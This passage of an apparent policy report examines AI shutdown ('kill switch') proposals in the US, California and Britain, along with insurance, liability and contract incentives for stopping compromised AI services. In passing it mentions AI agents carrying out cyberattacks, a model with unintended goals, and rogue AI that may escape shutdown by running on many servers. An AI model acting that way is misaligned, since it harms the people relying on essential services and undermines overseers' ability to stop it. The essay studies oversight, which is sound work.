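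The bill might also not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Its definition excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and its sponsors must reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before 3 January. Its chances are better than those of many AI bills because both Republicans and Democrats support a kill switch. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, backed one in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

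Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would similarly let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress and California adopted all these proposals, two federal departments and a state could each stop the same model. A bank that relied on the model would then need to know whether one authority could keep it off after another had allowed it back on.

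### Britain's proposals and official advice

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off AI systems or whole data centres in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give operators as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to fix the problem and monitor for new ones before restarting.

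Regular exercises would improve on the American proposals, but they would test the switch and not the fallback. Closing a data centre also stops everything else that runs there. If the hospital's backup software ran in the same building as the compromised AI, the shutdown order would be a common-cause failure, because it would disable both.

In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed another amendment, for a "last-resort" power to shut down a malfunctioning model. The government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

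Official guidance comes closer to what an operator needs, but it is voluntary. In December 2025 CISA and its partners abroad published principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the equipment that runs power grids, water plants and factories. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, design the AI so that its failure does not disrupt critical operations, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. They also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. The British cybersecurity centre's August 2026 advice on agents is more useful for making sure that an agent has really stopped.

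| Text | Who could stop the AI | Duty to keep the service running | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 1047** | The developer | Consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Vetoed in 2024 |
| **Montana's draft** | The operator | Test a fallback and a plan for running without the AI | Removed before passage |
| **Montana's Act** | No new power | Write a risk management policy | In force since April 2025 |
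| **EU AI Act** | The operator's staff | None specific; a backup is an optional way to make the system robust | Law, but high-risk duties postponed |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | DHS, through the developer | DHS must consider requiring a backup; the developer notifies users | In a House committee |
| **California's new proposal** | State officials, if a developer refuses | None in the governor's summary | Recommendation only |
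| **UK Commons amendment** | The government | Hold emergency exercises at data centres | Not endorsed by the government |

### Paying for a shutdown

Financial incentives can change when an operator stops a system, even without new shutdown powers. In the earlier example, most of the $500 million that criminals could steal belongs to people other than the bank, so the bank waits until it is 50 percent sure its system is compromised, while society would want it to act at 10 percent.

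Cyber insurance often covers income a company loses when an attack disrupts its computers. Some policies also cover a *voluntary shutdown*, in which the company switches off its own systems to limit an attack. The table shows how different policies would change the bank's decision, ignoring premiums.

| Insurance | Bank's cost if it shuts down | Bank's cost if it leaves a compromised system on | Bank's threshold |
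|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
| **80% of shutdown losses** | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| **80% of shutdown losses, only if the compromise proves real** | $10 million if real, $50 million if not | $100 million | 36% |
| **80% of theft losses** | $50 million | $20 million | Never shuts down |
| **80% of both** | $10 million | $20 million | 50% |

A policy that pays only for theft makes the problem worse, because the insurer takes over most of the cost of waiting. Covering both losses equally doesn't change the threshold for shutting down. The best policy here pays for a shutdown on reasonable suspicion, even if the alarm is false. If the policy pays only when the compromise proves real, the bank's expected cost is $50 - 40p$ million dollars for shutting down and $100p$ million for continuing, so it waits until $p$ reaches 36 percent. Insurers have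 good reason to ask for proof of a compromise, since a company could otherwise claim for an outage it caused itself, but they could instead ask for evidence of what the staff knew at the time.

Policies also tend to have a waiting period before they pay. Suppose the bank's $50 million loss builds up evenly over three days and the insurer covers 80 percent of losses after the first 12 hours. The bank then bears about $16.7 million, and its threshold is about 17 percent. The policy pays nothing for outages shorter than 12 hours, so it doesn't help with the short precautionary pauses that are often the best choice.

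Insurance can also weaken the case for a fallback. Without insurance, the bank's older program would save it $40 million each time it shut the AI down, but with 80 percent cover it would save the bank only $8 million. An insurer could correct this by charging the bank less if it tests its fallback, or by making the test a condition of cover.

When a developer withdraws a model from everyone, insurers may face many claims at once. If 100 similar banks each claimed $40 million, insurers would owe $4 billion. An insurer might cap such claims or exclude government-ordered shutdowns. Such an exclusion would leave operators uninsured for the kind of shutdown the new bills address. The bank should also check whether its policy covers an AI with unintended goals, which may not count as an attack or an ordinary system failure.

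### Liability for stopping and for waiting

American negligence law already has a rule that looks very much like the shutdown threshold. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution when

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of that harm. If the precaution is a shutdown, this is the same as $S < pH$. Suppose a court would make the bank pay the full $500 million if it left a compromised system running above the 10 percent threshold. At 11 percent, the bank would expect to lose $55 million by continuing and $50 million by stopping, so it would stop.

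A court would have trouble applying the rule because it would already know that the system was compromised. If the bank had honestly put the probability of a compromise at 5 percent, a jury might look back at the same evidence and decide that 20 percent was more realistic. A bank that expects this will shut down too readily. A record of the evidence it had and the alternatives it considered would give the bank some protection.

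The court would also have to decide whose burden counts. Most of the harm from stopping the hospital's alarm screening falls on patients. If the court counted only the hospital's extra wages, it could find the hospital negligent for leaving the system on, even when that was the right choice. Patients harmed by a shutdown could sue as well, so a hospital without a fallback might face a claim whichever choice it made.

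Recent proposals mainly increase liability for failing to shut a system down. According to Crowell & Moring, two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people hold developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. Such liability would lead a company that currently bears little of the harm it does to others to shut its system down sooner. But more liability could make a company shut down too soon if it already bears most of that harm and little of the harm from an outage.

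A developer's terms may excuse it for suspending a model when the law requires the suspension, as Anthropic's did in the Fable 5 case, but not when the developer chooses to suspend the model itself. This gives the developer a reason to wait for a government order, even though it probably knows about the danger before the government does. Legislators could extend the same protection to developers that voluntarily suspend a model on reasonable evidence of danger. To avoid rewarding a lack of preparation, they could limit this protection to developers that had tested a fallback with their essential customers.

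### What a contract could promise

A developer's promise of notice before it retires an old model is of little use in an emergency. Anthropic, for example, has had a policy of giving at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is enough time for many customers to test a replacement. A developer that suspects a compromise cannot give that much notice.

The usual compensation is also small. If the bank pays a developer $200,000 a month and the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, the bank could recover at most $2.4 million, less than 5 percent of the $50 million that a shutdown costs it. The developer will therefore give the bank's losses little weight when it decides whether to withdraw the model and how much to spend on a backup.

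A large penalty for withdrawing the model would make the developer take those losses seriously, but the developer might then leave a dangerous model running to avoid paying. A better contract would let the developer withdraw the model at any time without penalty, and make it pay if the promised backup is not working within, say, 20 minutes. The developer could reduce its costs by preparing properly, and the contract would give it no financial reason to delay a shutdown.

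The contract should define the backup precisely, because a loose definition would allow another copy of the same model. It should reserve enough capacity for the bank's busiest hour, when other customers may be moving to the same backup. It should also give the bank the right to test the switch to the backup without warning, and a phone number that someone answers at night. If the developer cannot provide an independent backup, the bank should know this when it signs, because it will have to build its own.

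A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small hospital probably can't. Governments could help by insisting on these terms when they buy AI systems themselves. In September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk. If the state also demanded a tested fallback, smaller buyers might be able to copy its terms.

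### The dispute over state powers

A government's clear advantage in deciding on a shutdown is that it can consider the harm to everyone. It can overrule a company that would rather wait. It can also order several developers to stop at once, which can reduce each one's fear of losing customers to the others.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June also supports the case for a legal power designed for shutdowns. The government used export law, which Lieu's office called awkward, and its order covered foreign nationals whether or not they were doing anything dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order the suspension of particular accounts or patterns of use. Such an order might have been enough, but the bill would apply only if the danger met its definition of an incident.

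Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of American voters supported requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability. Keeping that capability barely affects the public, so the poll is poor evidence of how people would feel about an order that closed their bank's payment system for three days.

#### Misuse and error

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company or favour its competitors. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic after their dispute over military uses makes this fear plausible. The AI Kill Switch Act provides some protection against abuse, because DHS must explain each order to Congress and a court can review it. But an official could threaten a shutdown privately, and if the company gave in, there would be no order to review. When companies submit non-public information, the bill also exempts it from freedom of information requests. This protects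 security secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

Honest mistakes may be more common. A department that has never run a hospital could easily underestimate what will happen when the screening stops. It may also have to rely on the developer for evidence of the danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that standards such as California's "emergency" leave officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific, but its most measurable trigger is met only after ten deaths or $100 million of damage, so a clearer trigger may mean a later shutdown. Legislators could accept a vaguer standard for an order that lasts a day, and require stronger evidence and a court's approval to extend it. They could also let operators of essential services request a partial exemption while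 they move to a fallback, as long as the AI is not endangering the people they serve.

#### An attack on the switch

Anyone who took control of a government switch could disable hospitals, banks and power companies at once. The UK amendment would carry more of this risk than the American bill, because it requires shutdown equipment in every data centre it covers. Under the American bill, the developer would carry out the order and DHS would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. An attacker could still forge an order, so the developer would need a quick way to verify it.

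One solution is to require any two of three officials to approve an order. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of stealing each official's credentials in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.03 percent. If each official is also unreachable 5 percent of the time, fewer than two would be available about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if one official had sole authority. The arrangement is harder to abuse and more likely to work, unless all three officials keep their credentials on the same compromised network.

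#### How far an order reaches

The British government objects that a national shutdown has little effect on an AI that runs abroad. That raises the shutdown threshold, because the shutdown would prevent less of the harm. Suppose a British order would cut off every British user of a dangerous model, including hospitals, but prevent only a tenth of the harm because the model would keep running on servers elsewhere. A threshold of 10 percent would then rise to 100 percent.

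The objection is much weaker when the danger is in the service itself. If an intruder is using an AI to suppress alarms in British hospitals, disconnecting it from the hospitals stops most of the harm, wherever the servers are. The same is true if criminals are using a British data centre to launch attacks. The government's reply is therefore a good argument against expecting a British switch to stop a rogue AI worldwide, but not against having a switch for compromised services in Britain.

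Even in the United States, where many of the largest developers are based, a shutdown order may not reach every copy. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so turning off individual servers may not stop them. The AI Kill Switch Act covers models that a company hosts or offers through a similar service, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. An order to stop supplying it could leave responsible customers without updates while criminals kept using their copies. For such models, the hospital's ability to disconnect the system and keep working without it would be more useful than an order to the developer.
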